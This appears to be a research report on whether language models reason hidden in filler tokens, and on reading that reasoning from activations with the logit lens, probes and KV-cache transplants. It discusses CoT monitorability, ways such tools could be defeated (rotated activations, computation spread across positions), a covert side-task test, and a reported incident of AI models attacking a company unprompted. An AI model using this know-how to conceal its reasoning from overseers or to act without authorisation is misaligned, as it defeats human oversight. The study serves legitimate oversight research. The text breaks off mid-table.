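# Whether training can make a model's hidden reasoning harder to read from its activations

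## What is hidden reasoning, and how can it be read from a model's activations?

Hidden reasoning is computation that affects a language model's answer but leaves no readable trace in the text the model writes. A chain of thought (CoT), by contrast, is readable text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied models that had to answer without a CoT. For example, they asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, told the model to reply with only a number, and put a row of dots between the question and the answer. To calculate the answer, a model has to retrieve the two atomic numbers, 74 and 6, and add them, but the transcript shows only the question, the dots and "80".

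Dots used in this way are called filler tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) defines them as a sequence that is the same for every question and so carries no information about any particular problem. In most of the experiments, the researchers typed the dots into the prompt, but one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, also produced its own when shown examples.

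Brauer and her colleagues recovered most of the unwritten numbers from the models' internal state, but those models had no incentive to conceal anything. It is an open question whether training could make a model spread its intermediate results over so many positions, layers and directions that no single place shows them clearly. This report calls that arrangement distributed computation. To judge how feasible it is, we need to know where the model holds the 74 before writing it down.

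### Where the unwritten numbers are

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. For example, *PatchLens* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In DeepSeek V3, one of the two models that Brauer and colleagues examined most closely, each vector has 7,168 entries and passes through about 60 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. This view of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The value of the residual stream at a given layer and position is an example of an activation.

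The corrections come from multilayer perceptrons, which work on one position at a time, and attention, which moves information between positions. In attention, each position computes a query, compares it with a key at every position up to its own, and averages the values stored at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Since the keys and values at a position don't change when more text arrives, the software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of computing them again.

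Through attention, a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. A dot before the question therefore can't help the model work on it, and Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed there. A dot after the question can draw on "tungsten" and "carbon". Although the dot is meaningless as text, the model has 7,168 numbers at its position in every layer and can use them to do some work on those words. The position that produces the answer can then retrieve the results from the cache.

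### Wider but not deeper

Fifty dots give the model fifty more vectors to work on in parallel, but each vector still goes through the same 60 or so layers. Attention carries information only to later positions and higher layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps can each build on the result of the one before, however many dots there are.

Writing a step down gets around this. If the model writes "tungsten is 74", that result becomes input to the next pass, which starts with 74 given and has all of its layers still to use. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for reading the CoT on the fact that written text is a transformer's only route from later layers to earlier ones, so any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through it. A dot also goes back in as input, but it is the same dot whatever the model has computed,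 so it carries no intermediate result.

Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows the difference. Euclid's method is a series of divisions, each of which needs the remainder from the one before. Another method tests every candidate divisor at once and keeps the largest that divides both numbers, which takes far more computation in total but very few sequential steps. Filler helps with the second method but barely helps with the first.

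Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), of Google DeepMind, quantify this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length, in elementary operations, of the longest computation a model can perform between one interpretable step, such as a written token, and the next. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they derived an upper bound of 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. If 200 dots follow a prompt of 200 tokens, T doubles and the bound rises by eight operations, on a total of over 4,400. The increase comes only from attention having more positions to sum over.

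Theoretical results support the same division of labour between filler tokens and layers. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) let each filler token stand for one gate or wire of a logic circuit and showed that two transformer layers can then compute one layer of the circuit. More filler allows a larger circuit of the same depth, and they proved that this enlarges the set of functions that transformers with low-precision arithmetic can compute. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved a limit on what filler can add. They showed that a slightly idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers, given filler whose length grows polynomially with the input, can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size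 whose gates may take majority votes. Going further takes more depth, for instance by running a block of layers repeatedly. All of these theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and they don't show that ordinary training finds it.

Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported in *Fortune* that part of OpenAI's Astra model repeats layers, so the technique is no longer only theoretical. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to a statement reproduced in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). If so, the fixed-height picture still holds, but with a larger number for the height.

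### Reading the residual stream

At the top of the stack the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. It rescales the vector, multiplies it by an output matrix W_U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities: raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total. The logit lens applies exactly this procedure to a residual vector h taken from a given position at some layer in the middle:

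p = softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Suppose a toy model has residual vectors with two entries and a vocabulary of three tokens, "74", "6" and "80". Its Norm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries (real models also multiply each entry by a learned weight, which this example omits). At a position where the text shows only a dot, h is (7, −1) at a middle layer. The mean of the squares is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, so Norm divides by 5 and gives (1.4, −0.2). At a late layer, h is (5, 5), and Norm again divides by 5 and gives (1, 1).

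| Token | Row of W_U | Score, middle layer | Probability | Score, late layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | (2, 0) | 2.8 | 71% | 2 | 21% |
| 6 | (0, 2) | −0.4 | 3% | 2 | 21% |
| 80 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.8 | 26% | 3 | 58% |

The lens gives "74" in the middle layers and "80" near the final layer. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens and a readout for every layer at every dot, but the arithmetic is the same.

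*What do your logits know?* (2026) interprets the result as the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing more. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why a half-finished vector might make sense when read this way. Each layer only adds to what is already there, which tends to keep the vector in the same coordinates from bottom to top, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. Nothing enforces these tendencies. The post describes a hypothetical model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but first rotates the vector at each layer. The lens would return nonsense for this model, even though the rotations would lose no information.

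A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a model's activations. The usual kind is linear and estimates the probability that the fact holds as σ(w · h), where h is the activation vector, w is a learned vector and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the tungsten question, an auditor could collect residual vectors at the dots from a few thousand similar sums, label each by whether the first element's atomic number is above 50, fit w on most of them and test it on the rest. Because w can point in any direction, a probe does not depend on the output matrix and could still be fitted after a fixed rotation of the activations. However, it needs labels, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what to look for, a drawback emphasized in teaching material from the Bau Lab. A probe's success also doesn't prove that the model uses the fact. Baherwani and colleagues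 gave this caution about their own probes, which they trained to predict the correct answer from activations averaged over the filler.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. A KV-cache transplant is the version that suits filler tokens. For example, the experimenter runs the model on gold plus carbon, where the answer is 79 + 6 = 85, and saves the keys and values at the filler dots. The experimenter then runs it on tungsten plus carbon, replacing only the entries at those positions with the saved ones. If 85 becomes more likely even though the question still mentions tungsten, the answer depends on what the dots' positions hold. Brauer and colleagues used pairs like this one, with one element in common,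 to trace each number separately. A transplant can show that the content at the dots matters without showing what the content is. Because it doesn't require the content to be legible, it could expose hidden reasoning that both a lens and a probe had missed.

### Why written reasoning matters to overseers

Developers watch their models partly through CoT monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Kahn lists it among the methods companies now use to catch unauthorised actions by AI agents. Investigators also read CoTs after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that this was one of the only ways they could piece together what had happened. In tests reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that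 read the CoT did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions.

The position paper by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave two reasons why this works. On hard enough tasks, a model needs to write its reasoning down because its serial depth is limited. On easier tasks, it often does so without needing to. They called the opportunity "fragile" because ordinary choices by developers could remove it. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers might let the CoT drift away from legible English. Training the CoT directly, to make it shorter or better-looking, might make it a worse record of how the model reached its answer. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing at all. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can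 tell from the available evidence what a model is doing, and to publish the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now has a chapter of nearly thirty pages on monitorability.

The argument from need should still hold for tasks that depend on long serial planning, because filler tokens do not lengthen the chains of reasoning a model can complete without writing them out. But filler tokens may well increase the number of broad, shallow tasks a model can do without written reasoning, and for those tasks a clean-looking CoT is weak evidence of anything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged more generally that when a model does not have to think out loud, monitoring its CoT can catch some misbehaviour but cannot by itself give strong evidence of safety. An overseer who wants stronger evidence has to examine the activations.

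### Three meanings of "hidden"

People who call a model's reasoning hidden may mean that it is absent from the text, that a given tool cannot read it, or that no tool can. Each claim requires different evidence.

It is easiest to establish that reasoning is absent from the text. If a model is more accurate with dots than without them, and the dots are the same for every question, then the text does not show what produced the improvement. This comparison does not show whether the reasoning can be read from the activations. As Brauer and colleagues point out, an auditor who can inspect the model's activations may still find reasoning that the text does not show.

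When one tool fails to read a model's reasoning, another may still succeed. If the model in the three-token example stored its vectors rotated by a quarter turn, (7, −1) would become (1, 7). The logit lens would then give scores of 0.4, 2.8 and 2.4, and its top token would be "6", with a probability of 57%, instead of "74". The vector would still contain the same information. An auditor who knew about the rotation could undo it in one line of code, and one who didn't could fit a probe to labelled examples. This rotation would therefore defeat the logit lens but few other tools.

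The claim that no tool can read the reasoning is far stronger, and many failed attempts do not prove it. Taken literally, it is hard to defend when the auditor has the weights, because the auditor can inspect and patch every number that goes into the answer. A weaker version might be true, which is that turning those numbers into a description a person can understand would take more resources than any realistic auditor has. Brauer and colleagues limited their conclusions to cooperative models and to tasks with nameable intermediate results. They left open whether a more sophisticated auditor could still decode a model trained to distribute its computation. The answer depends on the auditor and on what that auditor is allowed to know about the training.

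## Do models gain from filler tokens they were never trained to use?

In 2023 the answer appeared to be no. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with rows of periods, which Brauer and colleagues summarise as having no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, likewise reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. They also trained small transformers that did use filler, so the failure could not be a limit of transformers in general, and they cautioned against assuming that larger models would fail too.

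Some larger models have since gained a good deal from filler tokens without being trained to use them, while others still gain nothing. Even a clear rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model is working on the question at the filler positions.

### Arithmetic and chained facts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported gains across several model families in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). He tested 17 models with filler on two sets of problems. The first contained generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The second contained 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds from an American contest for middle schools. Each prompt included ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. After the question, he added filler that counted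 from 1 to 100 for arithmetic, or from 1 to 300 for the competition problems.

With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 46.8% to 58.7% on arithmetic and from 45.2% to 51.0% on the competition problems. More filler helped up to a point. On arithmetic, a count to 30 already gave 56.5%, and a count to 1,000 gave 55.5%, less than the count to 100. Repeating the problem several times helped the best models about as much as filler did, and often helped weaker models more than filler did. Repeats are not strictly filler, because they differ from question to question. But Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, already gained from them, which suggests that the ability is not new.

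Most of the 17 models gained little or nothing from filler. On the competition problems, nine showed no statistically significant change, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and all three versions of Claude Haiku. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 only just passed the usual 5% threshold, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.031. That is weak evidence with 17 tests.

Greenblatt's next study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), used questions in which the model needs one fact to recall the next. One three-hop question is what year the Oscar-winning best actress for a film released in (1900 + the atomic number of gold) was born. The model has to recall that gold's atomic number is 79, that Sally Field won for a 1979 film, and that she was born in 1946. With a count from 1 to 300 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions and from 46% to 60% on two-hop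 ones. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop ones.

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%, and he avoided combinations that a model might have memorised. Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and got 96.8% of the chained questions right when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge can't explain many of the failures.

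No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions, with or without filler. A fixed number of layers would produce a limit like this, but the limit also depends on how hard each hop is. When Greenblatt put lookup tables for every hop into the prompt and repeated the tables and the problem, Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly. Recalling a fact from memory may take more layers than copying it from a table.

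Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt began the model's reply for it, capped the length at 20 tokens and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned in text that the service did not return, but he put the chance that this badly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%, partly because lifting the cap changed little. Marking responses with reasoning as wrong can also make filler look harmful. In the arithmetic test, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, whereas ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. Greenblatt notes that some amounts of filler make Gemini models return reasoning far more often, which likely explains the drop.

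### Which models gain, and on which tasks

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models, using 1,000 problems per task. The tasks were arithmetic problems that followed Greenblatt's recipe, multiplying two four-digit numbers, and counting the variables in a snippet of code. They used 17 kinds of filler, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, the digits of pi, animal names, dots and the word "pause", but tested the full range on only a few models. To compare all 13 models, they used a count from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens) and left out the code task because it was too easy for most models. The table shows some of the results.

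| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
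| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

With 1,000 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so differences of two or three points may be noise. The arithmetic result for Opus 4.5 is well outside that range and almost the same as Greenblatt's, although a different group ran the test on different problems.

A model needs some skill at a task before filler helps. Seven of the 13 models scored under 25% on arithmetic without filler, and none of those seven gained more than three points with it. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic and 98.5% of the multiplication right without filler, so these tasks can't show whether filler helps it. If a newer model shows no gain from filler, the questions may just have been too easy.

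Baherwani and colleagues flag the biggest gain in their study as unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. But when they asked it to produce counting filler, it ignored the instruction not to reason and wrote out its working in about 90% of its replies, which they discarded. If a model tends to write out its working on harder problems, the remaining replies are mostly to easy ones, and a high score on them does not carry over to the full set.

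Results from Opus 4.5 give an idea of the size of this selection effect. Without a prefilled opening, the model wrote out reasoning in 61% of its replies and scored 67.4% on the others. When the researchers started its replies with "Answer:", the reasoning almost disappeared and the score fell to 57.0%. They could not do this with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, because the companies' interfaces do not let users start those models' replies. For Opus 4.6, a setup that cut the share of replies with reasoning to 68% also lowered accuracy to 80.8%, as one would expect if selection accounts for part of the gain.

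Brauer and colleagues found larger and cleaner gains in two open-weight models, on four tasks that they chose for their identifiable intermediate values.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a looked-up name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
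| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; find 3da − 79 | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

The largest gain, on systems of equations, is surprising because each step depends on the one before. In the example, the model has to compute 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. Filler can't add layers for more steps. But the existing layers are evidently enough for four short steps, since DeepSeek V3 got nearly a third of these problems right without filler. The extra positions may make each step more reliable.

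Filler can change many answers in both directions and still produce only a small net gain. On questions asking for the sum of two facts, counting filler turned 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right. The net gain was only about three points, so filler must also have turned roughly 6% from right to wrong.

The effect of filler on the same model can vary widely between tasks. Greenblatt had found a small, statistically insignificant change for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic, from 16.7% to 18.0%. Brauer and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 480B, which improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Testing a model on one kind of problem therefore can't show that it is unable to use filler.

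### When the model writes the filler

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the filler. In ordinary use, a model would have to produce its own. Brauer and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, after suppressing its written reasoning. When they supplied the filler, its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on the sum of two facts and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations. They then gave it examples and told it not to reason in words. It produced filler in 71% of attempts, and on those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25. This measurement is less clean than the one with supplied filler because it leaves out the other 29% of attempts. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar result with Opus 4.5, which reached 82.0% on multiplication when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly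 and 80.7% when they supplied the same word.

Ordinary words can serve as filler too. *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* (2026) describes a test in which models copied "the quick brown fox" up to 240 times before answering an arithmetic problem. The problem length at which Opus 4.5 got half of the answers right rose from about five operations after one copy to about six after 240. Sonnet 4 improved modestly, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 showed no clear effect. The gain for Opus 4.5 levelled off at 0.8 of an operation. The model gained as much from a prose passage it was given as from one it wrote itself, so there was no sign that it was storing intermediate results in its choice of words.

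These gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. In the same post, Opus 4.5 scored over 99% at every problem length when it could reason before answering.

### Does a gain mean that the model is reasoning over the filler?

The prompt in Greenblatt's study told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", and this remark could have improved the answers even without extra computation. After a reader raised this objection, Greenblatt tested it on Opus 4.5 with the competition problems. The model scored 45.2% without filler and 51.1% with filler and his usual prompt. When he kept the filler but removed the remark, it scored 50.4%, and when he called the filler numbers "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1% again. When he kept the remark but removed the filler, it scored 45.8%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the filler tokens rather than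 the prompt's description of them.

Filler also helps more after the question than before it. Baherwani and colleagues found that "pause" tokens raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points when placed after the question and by 1.6 points when placed before it. On arithmetic, the score rose by 6.7 points with filler after the question and fell by 1.6 points with filler before it. The model would show this pattern if it worked on the question at the filler positions. But only filler after the question moves the answer further from the question, and that distance could itself affect the scores.

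If filler only gave a model more room to compute, its content should not matter. For Opus 4.5 it matters fairly little, and no type of filler lowered the model's accuracy. In tests by Brauer and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 scored about ten points lower on the one-fact task with scrambled counting and alphabet sequences than with orderly ones. Qwen3-235B was less consistent. In one set of multiplication runs without solved examples in the prompt, 13 of the 17 types of filler lowered its accuracy. With ten examples and the same amount of filler, all 17 raised it.

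Some filler changes the form of the reply. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right when Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own machines with ten examples. After a list of animals, fruits or colours, its score fell to nearly zero because it dropped the short answer format and produced very long outputs, so the fall is weak evidence about its ability to multiply. Similarly, a filler that made a model more likely to stick to the format could raise accuracy without any additional reasoning.

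The most direct challenge comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. The position that produced the answer could still attend to the question and the filler. Without solved examples, the model got 57.3% of the multiplication problems right with no filler, 60.9% with a count as filler, and 60.7% with the same count and the block in place. Almost all of the gain remained even though no information about the question could reach the filler.

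Other runs gave similar results. With ten examples and random numbers as filler, accuracy was 67.5% when only the question was blocked, 67.0% without the block, and 63.9% without filler. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from a shift in positions or in attention. The attention weights at any position add up to one, so a hundred extra tokens reduce the weight on the rest of the text, which could happen to help. The paper also cites Shi and colleagues (2025), who traced gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in the activations of the multilayer perceptrons and reproduced them by intervening directly on the model.

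How far this undermines the larger gains is uncertain. The gain in the blocking experiment was under four points, on one task in one model, and a general shift of attention would be a surprising explanation for the 30 points that DeepSeek V3 gained on systems of equations. KV-cache transplants in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 also suggest that the answer depends on what the filler positions hold. Outside researchers can't run either kind of test on Claude or Gemini without the weights, so the only evidence that those models compute at the filler positions is their accuracy.

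A model that answers a seven-step sum at once has done hidden reasoning, with or without filler. If that reasoning takes place where the model produces the answer, an auditor who searches the activations at the filler dots will find nothing and could mistake this for successful concealment. The auditor needs to know that the reasoning was at the positions they read before concluding that the model hid it from a logit lens.

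### A second computation alongside the first

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model carry out an instruction that its output does not mention. The system prompt told the model to multiply as usual but to reply "N/A" if the true product, x, met a certain condition. The easiest condition was that x is odd. The next was that x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and the hardest was that 4x leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. To comply, the model has to determine whether the product meets the condition before it starts writing its answer.

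With filler, Opus 4.5 correctly replied "N/A" to 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5%. Its accuracy on the remaining problems was the same as in the ordinary multiplication test, so it was not simply saying "N/A" more often. On the two harder conditions, the corresponding share rose from 8.7% to 10.0% and from 0.3% to 1.2%, but neither change was significant.

Without filler, Qwen3-235B never replied "N/A". When it wrote its own count as filler, it replied "N/A" for 98.8% of odd products and for 39.0% of those that met the second condition. But its accuracy on the even products dropped from 69.4% to 52.1%, and Baherwani and colleagues concluded that it had found a shortcut that made it worse at the main task.

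The result for Opus 4.5 is real but modest. About a quarter of the products are odd, so 11 points amount to about 27 problems out of roughly 250. The condition is also easy to check, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd. The model can tell from the last digit of each factor, without knowing the product. It was also following an open instruction and had no reason to conceal anything. Baherwani and colleagues present the test as evidence of a capability and do not claim that it reproduces realistic misbehaviour. An auditor who suspected this particular rule would be well placed to look for it with a probe, because the two factors provide an odd or even training label for every problem.

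## What can be read from the activations at filler tokens?

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have public weights, so outside researchers can check whether their filler positions hold any information. Brauer and colleagues measured where the attention at each position goes, read the residual stream with a logit lens, and swapped the contents of the filler between questions. They ran versions of the models compressed to about four bits per weight, after checking that filler still raised their accuracy.

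### From question to filler to answer

The attention measurements come from DeepSeek V3 answering the simplest kind of question, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. At the position that produces the answer, 70–90% of the attention goes to the system prompt and the solved examples, with or without filler. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. Adding filler lowers that share to 3–4% at the same layer, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The dots put 5–12% of their attention on the question in the middle layers, and at layer 40 the later dots put about 20% on earlier ones.

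Information could therefore pass from the question to the dots and from the dots to the answer, which Brauer and colleagues call a relay. But attention weights show only that this is possible. Transformers often send spare attention to uninformative positions, known as attention sinks, because the weights at each position have to add up to one. If the dots were only sinks, the same percentages could appear even if no useful information passed through the dots.

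### Where the numbers appear

For the lens maps, the researchers asked for the sum of two atomic numbers and added ten filler dots. At every layer and position, they applied the logit lens, discarded all tokens that were not numbers, and checked whether the top remaining token was the first atomic number, the second, or the sum. This filtering makes the test easier, since each of these numbers has to outrank only other numbers, not the whole vocabulary.

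DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 questions correctly. On those, the first number was clearest at the label "Filler:" before the dots, where it was the top number 78.7% of the time in layer 50. The second number was clearest at one of the dots, where it was the top number 57.8% of the time in layer 51. The sum reached 88.5% in layer 59, at the position that produces the answer. So for tungsten plus carbon, 74 typically appears early in the filler, 6 later, and 80 only at the end, in the last layers.

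The 80 is unsurprising, because so close to the top layer the lens is more or less reading the answer itself. The 74 and the 6 are more interesting because the model is not about to write them, since the correct token after a dot is another dot. The model also doesn't have to put the two numbers in different places, as every dot can attend to both element names.

When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, it had usually still retrieved both facts, since the maps for wrong answers show the two atomic numbers but not the sum. When Brauer and colleagues pooled the readings over the whole filler region, the correct sum was among the two highest-scoring numbers for 21.7% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 2.0% of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 11.2% and 0.7%. Part of this difference is expected, because a model about to answer 81 is unlikely to show the correct sum, 80, near its output.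 But a wrong answer doesn't imply that both atomic numbers will be visible, so their presence suggests that the model made its mistake in the addition.

DeepSeek V3 made a different kind of error on questions about capital cities. The city's name was among the top two words for 58.3% of its right answers but only 47.9% of its wrong ones, so some of the errors were probably failures to recall the city.

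On systems of equations, Brauer and colleagues compared the maps for 500 questions with no filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with a written CoT. Without filler, the intermediate values appear at the position that produces the answer, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With dots, the values keep that layer order but spread out across the filler. With a written CoT, each value appears just before the model writes it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more positions to compute across in its ordinary single pass, which is consistent with the limit on serial steps. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a visual comparison on one task and do not claim it shows that the underlying algorithms differ.

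The maps do not seem to result from the compression. When the researchers repeated the analysis on DeepSeek V3 at its original eight-bit precision, the first number and the sum peaked in the same positions, and the second number peaked four positions later.

### Swapping the filler between questions

A lens reading does not prove that the model uses the number, but a KV-cache transplant tests whether it does. The transplant does not depend on the lens, because the experimenter copies the stored content without interpreting it.

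Suppose the target question is Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the donor question is Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135). The experimenter copies the activations at the donor's dots into the target, then checks how high 135 ranks among the possible next tokens. Over 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11. The effect also appeared with as few as ten dots and when the filler was counting instead of dots, and it grew as the filler got longer.

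The transplant also works for values that the model has to calculate. Brauer and colleagues tested this on 409 pairs of questions about systems of equations, where each pair shared its final arithmetic but differed in the middle variable. The transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15.

Full swaps were much rarer. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of the one-fact pairs, or 22% of those where it had got the donor question right and the target question wrong. On the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changed answers were some third number. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend directly to the target question in the prompt, which conflicts with the information now held at the dots.

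These results count against one rival explanation as a full account of filler uplift in DeepSeek V3. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi et al., 2025) attributes the uplift to the extra tokens rescaling and shifting the activations of the meaningful tokens. If the dots did nothing else, their activations would be interchangeable between two questions with the same filler, and transplanting them would not favour the donor question's answer in particular. The dots could still have this effect as well as carrying information specific to the question, and the transplants do not show how much each contributes to the accuracy gain.

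Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the lens had found the right positions. They marked a position as holding the first atomic number if the lens ranked that number top in more than 15% of questions at one or more layers. They marked positions for the second number the same way. Of the 53 positions in the filler region with 50 dots, 12 qualified for the first number and 16 for the second, and a position could qualify for both. The researchers then paired questions that shared one element, so that only the other number differed, and transplanted the activations at different sets of positions from one question to the other. Before the transplant, the donor's answer ranked 88th in the pairs for the first number and 90th in those for the second.

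| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Places the donor's answer rose | Donor's answer given outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where the lens found it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where the lens found it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Transplanting the activations at about a quarter of the filler positions produces 93% of the effect for the first number, and transplanting under a third produces 85% for the second. The effects of separate groups of positions need not add up to the full effect, because the effect does not grow in proportion to the number of positions transplanted. This test is the best evidence in the paper that the lens readings reflect something the model uses. It is mostly confirmatory patching, which replaces many components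 at once to check a hypothesis, rather than exploratory patching, which sweeps through components one at a time to generate hypotheses (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

But a transplant copies everything stored at a position, including content that the lens cannot detect. The dots in the Kierkegaard run might influence the answer through the number 42, through the philosopher's name, or through some form of the fact that resembles no token. The table therefore confirms that the lens identified the right positions, but not that the model relies on the same directions in the vector that the lens reads. If the readable 42 were only a by-product, training might remove it without harming the answer.

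### Decoding without the answers

The researchers had to know the right numbers in advance to make the lens maps, but an auditor usually would not know them. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a four-stage pipeline that needs no training or labelled examples.

The first stage saves the residual stream at every layer and every filler position. The second applies the logit lens in the upper half of the model, from layer 30 to layer 60, and subtracts what is common to all questions. For a token t at a given layer and position,

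r(t) = P(t) − average of P(t) over all questions

where P(t) is the probability that the lens gives for the current question. If the lens shows "." with a probability of 0.90 at some dot whatever the question, r is close to zero and the token drops out. If it shows "74" with a probability of 0.30 for the tungsten question and 0.01 on average, r is 0.29. The third stage adds up r over all the layers and filler positions and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals, so a token can reach the list by being strong in a few places or faint in many.

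In the fourth stage, a judge model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the list and names the number or concept the model was working with, along with up to ten alternatives. The judge is not given the original question or the answer, but it is told that the tokens come from a model's internal state and, on the arithmetic tasks, whether to name one number or two.

One judge prompt includes the following ten tokens from the top of a list. They fit a question about boron (element 5) and neptunium (element 93).

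| Rank | Token | Score | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 硼 | 37.3 | Chinese for boron |
| 2 | Neptune | 13.5 | Neptunium |
| 3 | filler | 9.0 | Wording of the prompt |
| 4 | 93 | 8.7 | Neptunium's atomic number |
| 5 | 五号 | 7.0 | Chinese for "number five" |
| 6 | 5 | 6.1 | Boron's atomic number |
| 7 | Np | 4.8 | Symbol for neptunium |
| 8 | Californ | 4.4 | Californium, element 98 |
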